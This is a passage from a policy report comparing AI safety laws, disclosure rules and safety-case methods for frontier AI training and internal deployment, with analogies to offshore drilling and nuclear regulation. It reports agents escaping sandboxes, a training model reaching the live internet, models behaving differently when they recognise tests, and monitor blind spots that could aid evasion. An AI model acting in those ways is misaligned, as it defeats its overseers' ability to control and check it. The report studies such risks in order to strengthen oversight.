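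New York is also stricter about timing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Because of the second condition, a company cannot postpone the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree before a company can send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. That office can also make rules under the Act, so the duties may become more specific without a new law.

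Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the provisions on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duties to assess and summarise risk are similar to California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

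The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which dates from before final passage, adds a requirement that developers provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. This is meant to make claims about models easier for others to verify, but it would not make a general summary more specific.

The main new requirement is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Under the engrossed text, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reports, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted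 copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

An auditor could therefore find operations that no public document mentions. But the audit tests compliance, so leaving out an operation is a deviation only if the law or the developer's own framework required the developer to describe it. A more general framework gives the auditor fewer specific commitments to check. The auditor also does not have to check whether the developer reported incidents on time, because that duty is in a different section of the bill.

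### Company policies

Developers were publishing frameworks before any of these laws existed. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, but found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. A company may promise more than the law requires, and if it does so in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the promise becomes binding in California.

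The best-known policies are organised around capabilities and threats. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability levels at which a model could make severe harm much easier, and link safeguards to those levels. This is a sensible way to decide how much protection a model needs, but it is less helpful for working out which activities a company has carried out, because the same model might be in a closed test one day and have access to the company's training code the next.

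Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies on risk reports that assess threats across the company's models. These reports can be more informative than a framework because they describe the company's actual situation at a particular time. But a report organised by threat can still omit an operation, as the February report omitted the contractors' chat platforms.

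The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It covers how a company supervises itself through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor with enough access might examine particular operations, depending on its terms with the company.

### The regimes compared

The table shows how the legal texts cover the eight kinds of operation on the reviewer's list. "Named" means a text mentions that kind of operation and requires the developer to report something about it. "General wording" means the operation falls under a broader duty, which the developer could meet without mentioning the operation. No regime requires all seven attributes, so a developer may describe even a named operation in a single sentence.

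California, New York and Illinois share a column because their relevant provisions are nearly identical. The table covers large developers' routine documents. It leaves out incident reports, which could arise from any of the eight operations, and company policies, whose scope each company can change.

| Kind of operation | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs in which the model uses tools | General wording; unclear whether they count as "internal use" | General wording; high-level account of training |
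| Dangerous-capability tests with safeguards off | General wording; summary of assessments and results | Named; methods, results and random samples |
| Staff use of unreleased agents | Named as internal use; summary of any risk assessment | Named for versions of a marketed model; otherwise largely outside scope |
| Agents doing AI research on the developer's own systems | General wording, as part of internal use | Named for marketed models; description of use |
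| Tests run by contractors | General wording for outside evaluators; other contractor work may be outside scope | Named for independent evaluators; general wording for other contractors |
| Selected customers' access with reduced safeguards | General wording, unless the version is "substantially modified" | Named; differences between versions |
| Public release of agents that act on live sites and accounts | Named as a model release; no account of permissions required | Named as a model release; description of expected use |
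| Later changes to a released model | Named if the developer considers them substantial | Named if they materially undermine the safety justification |

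## How much detail to require and what may be withheld

Most of the legal texts let developers choose how much to write about an operation. Anyone who wants to require more detail has to decide how much, because detail takes time to write and read, and some of it would help attackers or competitors.

### Three levels of detail

A *general procedure* describes what staff normally do in a given kind of operation. *Operating limits for a class of operations* are bounds that every operation in the class must stay within, such as a maximum number of agents or a ban on internet access. A *notice* describes one operation, or one group of runs under the same conditions, before it begins.

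| Level | Cost | What a reviewer can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | Low: the company writes it once and revises it occasionally | Whether the procedure exists and, with access to records, whether staff usually follow it | It allows exceptions |
| Operating limits | Moderate: staff must set, measure and enforce each limit | Whether any given operation stayed within the limits | The limits are too loose, or nobody measures them properly |
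| Notice | High: each operation needs a writer and a reader | Whether this operation matched its description | Readers can't keep up, or writers copy the previous notice |

Stating limits instead of describing a procedure makes the largest difference for the least work. If a company sets "no internet access" as a limit for all cyber tests, a log of one connected test is evidence of a breach. The same log wouldn't contradict a statement that the company normally tests agents without internet access. But someone has to check that tests stay within the limit, or a configuration error like the one in Anthropic's cyber tests will go unnoticed.

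Notices contain the most information, but they take time to read. Suppose a company starts 40 groups of runs a week and each notice takes an hour and a half to read properly. Reading that one company's notices would take 60 hours a week, not counting follow-up questions. Notices therefore make most sense for the few operations that are especially dangerous or fall outside the usual limits. British offshore regulation and American nuclear regulation both divide the work in roughly this way.

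### Offshore wells: a safety case plus notices

An oil company cannot operate a production platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the company to submit the case at least six months before operations begin, unless the regulator allows a shorter period. The case must demonstrate that the company has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident and has an adequate system for managing them.

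Before work on a particular well, the operator must also send a notice. The usual period is 21 days, or ten for certain jobs on production platforms that don't involve drilling. The schedule *Particulars to Be Included in a Notification of Well Operations* (2015) lists the contents, including:

- the expected start and finish dates;
- any equipment that the safety case does not already describe;
- the barriers against losing control of the well, and the limits on safe operation;
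- other hazardous activities on the installation at the same time;
- a risk assessment, an independent examiner's report and the operator's response to it.

For an existing well, the operator must also give its history and state of repair. Several of these items correspond to attributes on the AI reviewer's list, with barriers taking the place of safeguards.

Under the regulations, no well operation counts as a material change to the safety case, so the operator does not have to revise the case each time it drills. Instead, the operator puts the changing details in the notice and must then follow the plans it gave there. If those plans change materially, it must tell the regulator as soon as practicable.

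According to guidance from the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, Britain required written consent for drilling until 1996 and then switched to notices, which are not requests for permission. If the regulator does not object, the operator may start when the notice period ends, but it remains responsible for safety and cannot treat the regulator's silence as approval. If the regulator objects, the operator must not start. Operators can appeal, so inspectors need substantial grounds to object.

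For routine work, the guidance also lets an operator submit a single "one-off" notice per installation, covering a list of standard jobs such as lowering instruments into a well on a wire. The notice needs no start dates, and a generic risk assessment is enough. It must still describe the company's policy on barriers, and the operator must report any departure from that policy as a material change. An AI developer could similarly submit one notice, with stated limits, for ordinary coding sessions by internal agents, and a separate notice for a test with safeguards off.

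### Nuclear plants: approval for what the analysis does not cover

Each American nuclear plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures and the analyses that support them. The federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the plant may depart from that report without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, defines a test or experiment "not described" in the report. It is any activity that uses or controls part of the plant outside the reference bounds of its design, or inconsistently with the report's analyses or descriptions. The plant needs a licence amendment first if the activity would require a change to the technical specifications in its licence, or would meet any of eight criteria. These are:

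1. a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report has evaluated;
2. a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction in a way the report has evaluated;
3. a more than minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. a more than minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report;
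6. the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceeding or altering a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. departing from the report's method of evaluation.

The plant applies the criteria itself. If it decides it does not need approval, it must write down why and keep its records of tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change, test and experiment, with a summary of the evaluation. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the NRC endorsed an industry method in June 2026 as an alternative to the eight criteria.

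NRC staff (1997) stress that the rule determines whether a change needs prior approval, not whether the change is safe. Their paper followed the discovery in 1995 that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had refuelled in a way that was outside its design basis. Refuelling is routine, so the activity alone would not have drawn attention. The problem was visible because the plant's safety report recorded the assumptions behind its analysis.

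An AI rule of this kind would need an equally definite baseline. If a developer's safety case assumed that internal agents could not start training runs, giving them that permission would make a new type of accident possible and so require approval. If the safety case used only general wording, the developer would rarely need approval.

### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire risk

A long document can be full of detail about the wrong things. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which the accident inquiry examined in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

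Haddon-Cave, the inquiry's author, told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the original manufacturers wrote the safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crew who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew that it existed. He said the case left 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, not properly closed or mitigated. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

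Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. In the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he also blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by taking months of uneventful internal use as reassurance about a model that had just received new permissions.

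Haddon-Cave recommended short "risk cases" rather than longer documents, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For AI, those people would include the engineers who know when a monitor was off. Haddon-Cave also quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Cullen thought that a safety case need not detail every risk assessment, and that it should be enough to refer to the methods and to where the details can be found.

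That is a good argument for keeping the main document short, provided that the reader can get the details it refers to. An inspector can ask for them, but a member of the public reading a system card cannot. Even an inspector has to read those details to check the main document's claims. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about cases that claim to have mitigated all identified hazards and refer the reader to a hazard log, where the mitigation turns out to be less clear-cut.

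### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Researchers disagree about how much AI regulation can borrow from these industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes three positions. The first is that existing controls would transfer with only minor adjustment. The second is that aviation and medical-device methods reveal hazards in machine learning, but need continuous monitoring after deployment to remain workable. The third, which Kierans and colleagues support, is that each legal tool should be matched to the kind of harm it handles best. They consider nuclear energy the most direct parallel for catastrophic risk, but accept that the sources and likelihood of such risks seem less clear for AI.

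That uncertainty makes half of the nuclear criteria hard to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate whether a change to a pump makes a known accident more frequent. AI developers have no comparable record of how often an agent deceives its monitors, so they would largely be guessing whether an increase was "more than minimal". The criteria about new types of accident and new methods of evaluation would be easier to adapt, because a developer could apply them by comparing a proposed operation with its own documents.

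A 21-day wait may be reasonable before drilling a well, but an AI company might change an agent's tools several times in that period, so it would have an incentive to write notices broad enough to cover anything it might do. A same-day notice would avoid the delay and still create a dated record, but the regulator could not object in advance.

Unlike a well, an AI agent can also search for a way past its barriers. OpenAI's long-running agent spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, so an accurate notice could have become wrong within the same day. For an agent like that, monitoring and stop conditions may deserve more space in the notice than the sandbox's design.

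### Reasons for withholding detail

Security is the developer's strongest reason for withholding detail. A published list of the actions that a monitor skips would help an intruder avoid detection, and might also help a later model trained on the list do so. Misuse is a related concern, since the tasks in a biological-weapons test could serve as instructions. But in both cases the sensitive part is usually narrow. A company can disclose that its monitor missed 8 per cent of actions without saying which ones, or publish a test's result without its questions. It can redact the rest and explain why.

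Trade secrets are harder to separate from what a reviewer needs. The number of agents in a run and its length are basic facts about its scale, but competitors may also learn about a company's computing budget and research plans from them. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended redactions to METR's findings on similar grounds. Publishing ranges and delaying publication would help, and the developer can give the exact figures to a regulator in confidence.

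Kierans and colleagues think developers also underestimate what they would gain from thorough documentation. They argue that it reduces a responsible company's exposure to legal liability, and that aviation's documentation rules made innovation easier by reducing uncertainty about liability. This argument is less likely to persuade a company whose records would reveal poor practice, which is the kind of company reviewers most need information from.

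Some developers may prefer general wording because their systems change quickly. Redaction doesn't solve this problem, because it protects secret information, and here the information just goes out of date. The offshore approach of putting changing details in short notices with dates and version numbers, rather than in the standing document, is better. It also reduces the legal risk of being specific, since a dated account of one test does not commit the company to running every later test in the same way.

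Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, accepts that some redactions are legitimate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, allows the company to redact or summarise test results and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety. Samadi would give partial credit for a redaction if the document explains what is missing and why, and leaves enough structure for a reader to assess the claim. Work that a document does not report at all would get little or no credit. Under this scheme, a developer would do better to redact a specific statement openly than to replace it with a vague one.

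Giving the full version to a regulator and a summary to the public answers many of these objections, but the public then has to trust the regulator's judgement. The regulator also acquires a collection of secrets that attackers would like to steal.

### The redaction rules in California and the EU

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's database permits a developer to redact a document it publishes under the law where this is necessary to:

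- protect its trade secrets;
- protect its cybersecurity;
- protect public safety;
- protect the national security of the United States;
- comply with any federal or state law.

The published version must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but the clause does not require the developer to send it to the state.

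These rules apply to frameworks and transparency reports. The Office of Emergency Services must instead restrict the confidential summaries of internal-use risks to staff with a specific need to know.

Developers have to explain what they redact, but not what they never wrote down. A company that writes "We test our models in secure sandboxes" has redacted nothing and has nothing to explain, while one that describes a particular test and blacks out the contractor's name has to justify the redaction. The rule therefore places the greatest burden on developers that disclose the most, unless another rule requires the detail.

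Under the EU code, a developer cannot withhold trade secrets from the AI Office. The European Commission's safety chapter allows redactions in the office's copy of the Model Report only where national security laws that apply to the developer require them.

The public is entitled to much less. If the developer has to publish a summary, the summary needs to include only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The developer may remove material to keep its safety or security measures effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the code does not require the developer to mark each removal.

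A reader in California can learn that a passage has been withheld, though the state may not have a copy of it. In the EU, the AI Office should have the passage, but the public may not know it exists.

### One sentence at three levels

Suppose that the invented company from the monitoring example publishes this sentence:

> We test our models' cyber abilities in secure sandboxes.

Rewritten as a general procedure, it might become:

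> Before each cyber test, an engineer checks that the sandbox has no internet access. An automated monitor reads the agents' commands, and our security team can stop the test.

A reviewer with access to the company could now ask for the engineer's checks and see whether any are missing. But the company has not disclosed how many commands the monitor reads, or how large a test can be. It could supply those bounds as operating limits:

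> Cyber tests with safeguards off use at most 50 agents for up to 24 hours each, in sandboxes with no internet access. The agents have no login details that work elsewhere. A monitor reads every command, and a person responds to each alert within 15 minutes. The head of security must approve any exception.

A single test with 60 agents and no approval would now be a breach. The reviewer still does not know whether the company has run two such tests or two hundred. A notice identifies one of them:

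> Test CT-118 will run from 4 to 6 May on model version K-2.3, with refusals and cyber filters off. Our contractor, Ashdown Testing, will run 40 agents for up to 20 hours each. They will have a command line, a network scanner we built, and logins for 12 dummy accounts. The monitor will read every command, and staff will respond to alerts within 10 minutes. The head of security approved the test on 1 May, after two engineers tried for a day to reach the internet from the sandbox and failed. Any outside connection will end the test. In March, a faulty proxy server let two agents reach a public website.

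This version includes all seven attributes. It is only a plan, so the company should add the actual figures and any failures after the test.

Some of these details could reasonably stay out of the public copy, as long as the regulator has the full one:

| Detail in the notice | Public version | Reason for the redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Model version K-2.3 | "Model B", with the same label in every document | Trade secrets |
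| Ashdown Testing | "An outside contractor" | Cybersecurity |
| 40 agents for up to 20 hours each | "Fewer than 50 agents, for less than a day each" | Trade secrets |
| The scanner's origin and the number of accounts | "A command line, a network scanner and dummy accounts" | Trade secrets and cybersecurity |
| The faulty proxy server | "A configuration fault gave two agents internet access in March" | Cybersecurity |

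The company should keep the rest in the notice, including the test number and dates, which an auditor needs to find the right records. If the dates are sensitive, the company can publish the notice a few months late. It should also keep the claims that records could disprove: that safeguards were off, that the sandbox had no internet access, that the monitor read every command and that staff responded within ten minutes. The notice should include the approval and the stop condition so that a reviewer can check whether the head of security signed and whether an outside connection ended the test.

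A company that redacted every sensitive word separately might instead publish this:

> In (date withheld), we tested (model withheld) with (safeguards withheld) in a secure sandbox.

Each redaction might be legally justified, but the redacted statement is about as informative as the sentence the company started with. To avoid this, the company should check whether any record could still prove the whole statement wrong after redaction. If none could, the company should restore a detail or state that only the regulator can check the claim.

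## Writing a safety case for a particular training run or deployment

A company uses a notice to tell a reviewer what it plans to do, and a safety case to argue that the plan is safe. The notice for test CT-118 recorded that two engineers had spent a day trying to reach the internet from the sandbox and had failed. A safety case for the test has to explain two things the notice left out: why a day was long enough, and what would protect other people's systems if the engineers had missed something.

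### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a structure that several recent AI safety cases use. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a system. *Evidence*, such as a test result, establishes a fact. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and the evidence is that it failed 50 hacking tasks. The argument has to include a reason to believe that a model that failed those tasks would also fail against real targets.

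A safety case can easily omit the argument connecting its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework that links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A reader of such a case could check the test scores but not whether the tests were hard enough to justify the claim.

A developer can build a safety case in five steps:

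1. List the ways the operation could cause severe harm, and decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Write a top claim that the risk is below that level, with the operating limits within which the claim holds.
3. Break the top claim into sub-claims that together would establish it.
4. Give evidence for each sub-claim, and argue that the evidence is sufficient.
5. Write down the doubts that could defeat each sub-claim, answer them where possible, and state which remain open.

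Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering the risk assessment comes first and the safety case reflects it. A developer that starts with the top claim may list only the hazards it already knows how to address.

The top claim must also define the harm. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to laws such as the EU's AI Act, and the company notes that its older Preparedness Framework, which has a different purpose, may define catastrophic risk differently. A claim that "catastrophic risk is low" could therefore be true under one framework and false under the other.

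### A worked example: staff use of an unreleased coding agent

Suppose that the invented company wants its engineers to use a coding agent that it has not released. Its top claim might be:

> From 1 to 30 June, up to 200 engineers may use model version K-3.1 as a coding agent, for at most 10,000 sessions in total. The agent can read our code and propose changes. It cannot approve changes, start training runs or reach the internet. Within these limits, the chance that it damages any system outside its assigned workspace is below 1 in 100.

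The last sentence is the claim about risk, and the rest sets the operating limits. The company then divides the claim into four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to act outside its workspace | No attempts in 3,000 test sessions | The tests may not resemble real work; the agent may behave better when it recognises a test |
| The monitor and on-call staff stop 95 per cent of attempts in time | The monitor reads every session; staff stopped 380 of 400 staged attempts | Real attempts may be harder to recognise; the drill took place in office hours |
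| The agent's permissions block nearly all the attempts that remain | None of 300 staged attempts got past them | The agent may keep trying for longer than the testers did |
| These conditions last all month | A daily check of the model version, permissions and monitor | Someone may change a setting that the check does not cover |

Arithmetic can partly check whether the sub-claims establish the top claim. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. The 3,000 test sessions therefore support a rate of at most one attempt per 1,000 sessions, or ten attempts in June. If staff stop 95 per cent of those, an average of half an attempt remains. By the same rule, the 300 staged attempts support a chance of at most 1 in 100 that an attempt gets past the permissions. Multiplying half an attempt by 1 in 100 gives a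 1 in 200 chance of damage, which is within the limit.

Now suppose the company replaces the evidence about its monitor with a general statement:

> We monitor internal use of our agents.

If the monitor read only half the sessions, the general statement would still be true, but about five of the ten attempts would go unread and staff would miss a few per cent of the others. The chance of damage would rise to about 1 in 19, and the top claim would be false. A reader who has only the general statement cannot calculate that chance, so the argument has a gap even if the other three sub-claims are sound.

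The calculation also depends on the assumption, not listed in the table, that an attempt the monitor misses is no more likely than any other to get past the permissions. But an unusually capable attempt might do both. If the attempts that the monitor misses had a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the permissions, the risk would be 1 in 20. The company would have to show that the two safeguards fail independently, or allow fewer than 2,000 sessions instead of 10,000.

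Counting uneventful sessions works for moderate harms such as this one, but not for catastrophes. By the same rule, a developer would need about 30 million years of uneventful operation to support the one-in-ten-million annual limit in Buhl and colleagues' example. A case about catastrophic harm therefore needs other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the harm. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible.

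OpenAI has published some evidence that would fit the second row of the table. The system in OpenAI's *Control Room* stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but most of the delay may come before that decision. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A safety case that cited only the 35 seconds would leave out the up to 18 minutes before review began. Control Room also covers research workloads, so a safety case for a coding agent used by staff would have to show that the agent runs on the same system.

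### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

In April 2025, OpenAI still based its safeguard requirements mainly on a model's capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models that reach the "High" level. Only models that reach the higher "Critical" level also need them during development.

The July 2026 post on the long-running agent was about a particular internal deployment. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added the session monitor, built new tests from the failures it had observed, and trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions.

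The post claims that limited access was safe enough to restore and gives evidence for this, though OpenAI did not present it as a safety case. The main evidence is the replay of past failures. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour, because of chance and because the original settings could not be recreated perfectly. A replay without incident might therefore mean that the safeguards had improved or that the model had happened not to misbehave. OpenAI adds that it saw no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after restoring access, but it does not give the number of sessions. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 uneventful sessions would still allow one serious failure in 100, while 30,000 would allow one in 10,000.

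After the Hugging Face breach that month, OpenAI began reviewing operations individually. It paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also adopted a rule that could serve as a stop condition in a safety case. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

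OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, extends this to a whole class of operations. The company believes developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, whatever the model's capability level. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

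Several of the guidelines address doubts like those in the worked example. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this would block further progress. They should also store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can edit them, which would give an investigator reliable records to compare with the safety case.

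The procedure for reviewing a case is more detailed. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training") that once the case is complete, someone else writes a "dissent report" on any flaws in it, with an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company must begin a plan to pause every affected run.

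In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the vetoes but would also give them to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He worries about relying on lists of risks, and thinks that for a sufficiently advanced AI even the full set of guidelines would not add up to a safety case. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The worked example supports this, because its first sub-claim is about how often the agent attempts misbehaviour. A company that recorded only successful attempts could not test that sub-claim against real use.

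The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not require a case for staff use of a coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, partly closes this gap. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The document also lists safety cases among OpenAI's new processes, though a safety review could involve much less than a full case.

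A new review at each stage makes sense because the safety argument has to change. During training, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring and gives frontier models no live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once staff are using a model, they can connect it to the internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. A safety case for training might depend on the sub-claim that the model cannot reach the internet. Once an engineer connected the model, that sub-claim would be false and the company would need other grounds for thinking the model safe.

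Some of the November wording is specific enough to use in a safety case. OpenAI states that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, so a single unmonitored one would make the statement false. Other parts are more general. For example, OpenAI states that its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, "may" review the company's decisions, so a reader cannot tell which decisions the group will review.

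OpenAI has published a procedure for writing and reviewing safety cases, and some of the evidence they might contain, but none of the three posts presents a completed case for a specific training run or deployment. Outsiders cannot see, for example, whether a dissent report has ever changed a plan. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, four outside groups will assess some of the safeguards from inside the company, work that OpenAI describes as "complementing our safety cases".

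Much of a completed case would be sensitive, especially the evidence about monitors and sandboxes. The company could redact the evidence and still publish the top claim, operating limits, sub-claims and unresolved doubts. Readers would then know what the company had promised and which parts of the argument it considered weakest.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's practice

Anthropic started earlier, publishing outlines of several safety arguments in 2024. It described them as "not full-fledged safety cases" and estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Its 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

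The risk reports Anthropic now issues are probably the closest public equivalent to a completed safety case, because they use evidence about real models to judge risk. But a reader could not use a company-wide report on sabotage risk to find the operating limits of one training run, or to check whether the run stayed within them.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2025, if a model reached an "alert threshold", the company would draw up a response plan for approval by internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Neither company appears to have published a completed safety case for a specific training run or internal deployment.

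With a capability threshold, a developer does not have to write a long argument about a model that could do little harm. But the developer has to test whether the model has reached the threshold, and the model may gain the capability between tests. OpenAI's proposal avoids this problem by requiring documentation for every frontier reinforcement-learning run, but it requires more writing and reviewing.

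### Templates and updates

If companies have to write many safety cases, they will want to reuse parts of them. Lee and colleagues propose *templates*, which lay out the claims, arguments and evidence for a whole case, and *patterns*, which are smaller pieces of reasoning that a writer can use in several cases. They also classify the types of claim, argument and evidence, because organisations currently use the same terms differently. For example, two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim".

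One of their patterns is for systems that have no agreed right answer to be measured against, so the developer compares the risk with that of an existing system. The invented company could use this pattern to argue that K-3.1 is no more dangerous than the agent its engineers already have. That would be easier than showing that K-3.1 meets a 1 in 100 limit, but it would establish little if the older agent were unsafe. Lee and colleagues observe that many of the systems developers use for such comparisons never received formal certification.

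Templates can also expose omissions. If every case has a space for the agent's network access, a reviewer will notice when a writer leaves it blank. But a writer can fill the space with a vague phrase such as "appropriate restrictions apply", and a template has no space for a hazard its designers did not foresee. Lee and colleagues demonstrate their framework on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so their example gives limited evidence of how well the framework would work for a frontier training run.

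Their other main concern is keeping a case current. An aircraft's software normally stays fixed after certification, whereas developers keep retraining AI systems and giving them new tools, so the evidence may soon describe an older version. Lee and colleagues build on proposals for "dynamic" safety cases, which connect claims to live measurements of the system. They envisage three pieces of software:

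- a *builder* that helps the developer write the case and updates it with new test and monitoring results;
- a *validator* that government bodies or accredited third parties use to check whether the case is complete and its evidence authentic;
- a *registry* that stores approved versions so that an overseer can trace the changes.

In the worked example, live measurements could detect a drop in the monitor's coverage from 100 to 90 per cent of sessions. That drop would raise the chance of damage from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 69, and the top claim would no longer hold. If the company fine-tuned the agent on 12 June, the builder could mark the first sub-claim as unsupported until someone repeated the 3,000 test sessions on the new version.

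The software would be less useful against unfamiliar failures, because it could measure only what its designers had thought to include. OpenAI's long-running agent misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured, so live scores from those tests would probably have looked normal. A person has to notice a new kind of failure and add a claim about it.

A company also has to decide in advance what it will do if a claim in its safety case fails. Otherwise it could keep the agent running and revise the case instead, perhaps by raising the acceptable risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. OpenAI's proposed plan to pause every affected run would prevent this if the company followed it. Keeping old versions of the case would also let a reviewer see that the company had changed the limit.

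### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases start too late. They also argue that AI researchers can't justify the method by its record in other industries unless they also adopt the techniques those industries use. The omissions they name include choices made during development, such as changing a model's training to limit its knowledge of dangerous weapons.

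In a 2024 paper that is another starting point for the field, Clymer and colleagues noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues made a similar point. Feakins and colleagues accept that these papers, which they criticise, mention development, but find the treatment thin.

OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer the complaint, because they require an argument while training is still under way. But they cover one stage of training, and Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case by stage. They criticise Hilton and colleagues' proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that each stage affects the next. In the worked example, whether K-3.1 behaves differently in tests depends partly on how the company trained it, so a case about staff use that ignored the training would leave out some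 of the best evidence on that question. The company can write a separate case for each stage as long as each one cites the relevant parts of the earlier cases.

Lee and colleagues give a reason why AI safety cases may have to depend more on testing. Engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification and can trace its behaviour to its parts, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A developer could document every design choice and still be unable to predict what the model would do. Feakins and colleagues reply that the older lessons still apply even though AI is new. The two positions are largely compatible, because a developer can record why it chose its training data and environments and then test whether those choices had the intended effect.

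Researchers disagree more sharply about "risk cases", which Haddon-Cave proposed using instead of safety cases after the Nimrod accident. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant as a replacement, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But the ministry's decision not to replace safety cases is weak evidence against using both. OpenAI's dissent report is a similar idea, and could be valuable if its author has enough time and access to find real flaws.

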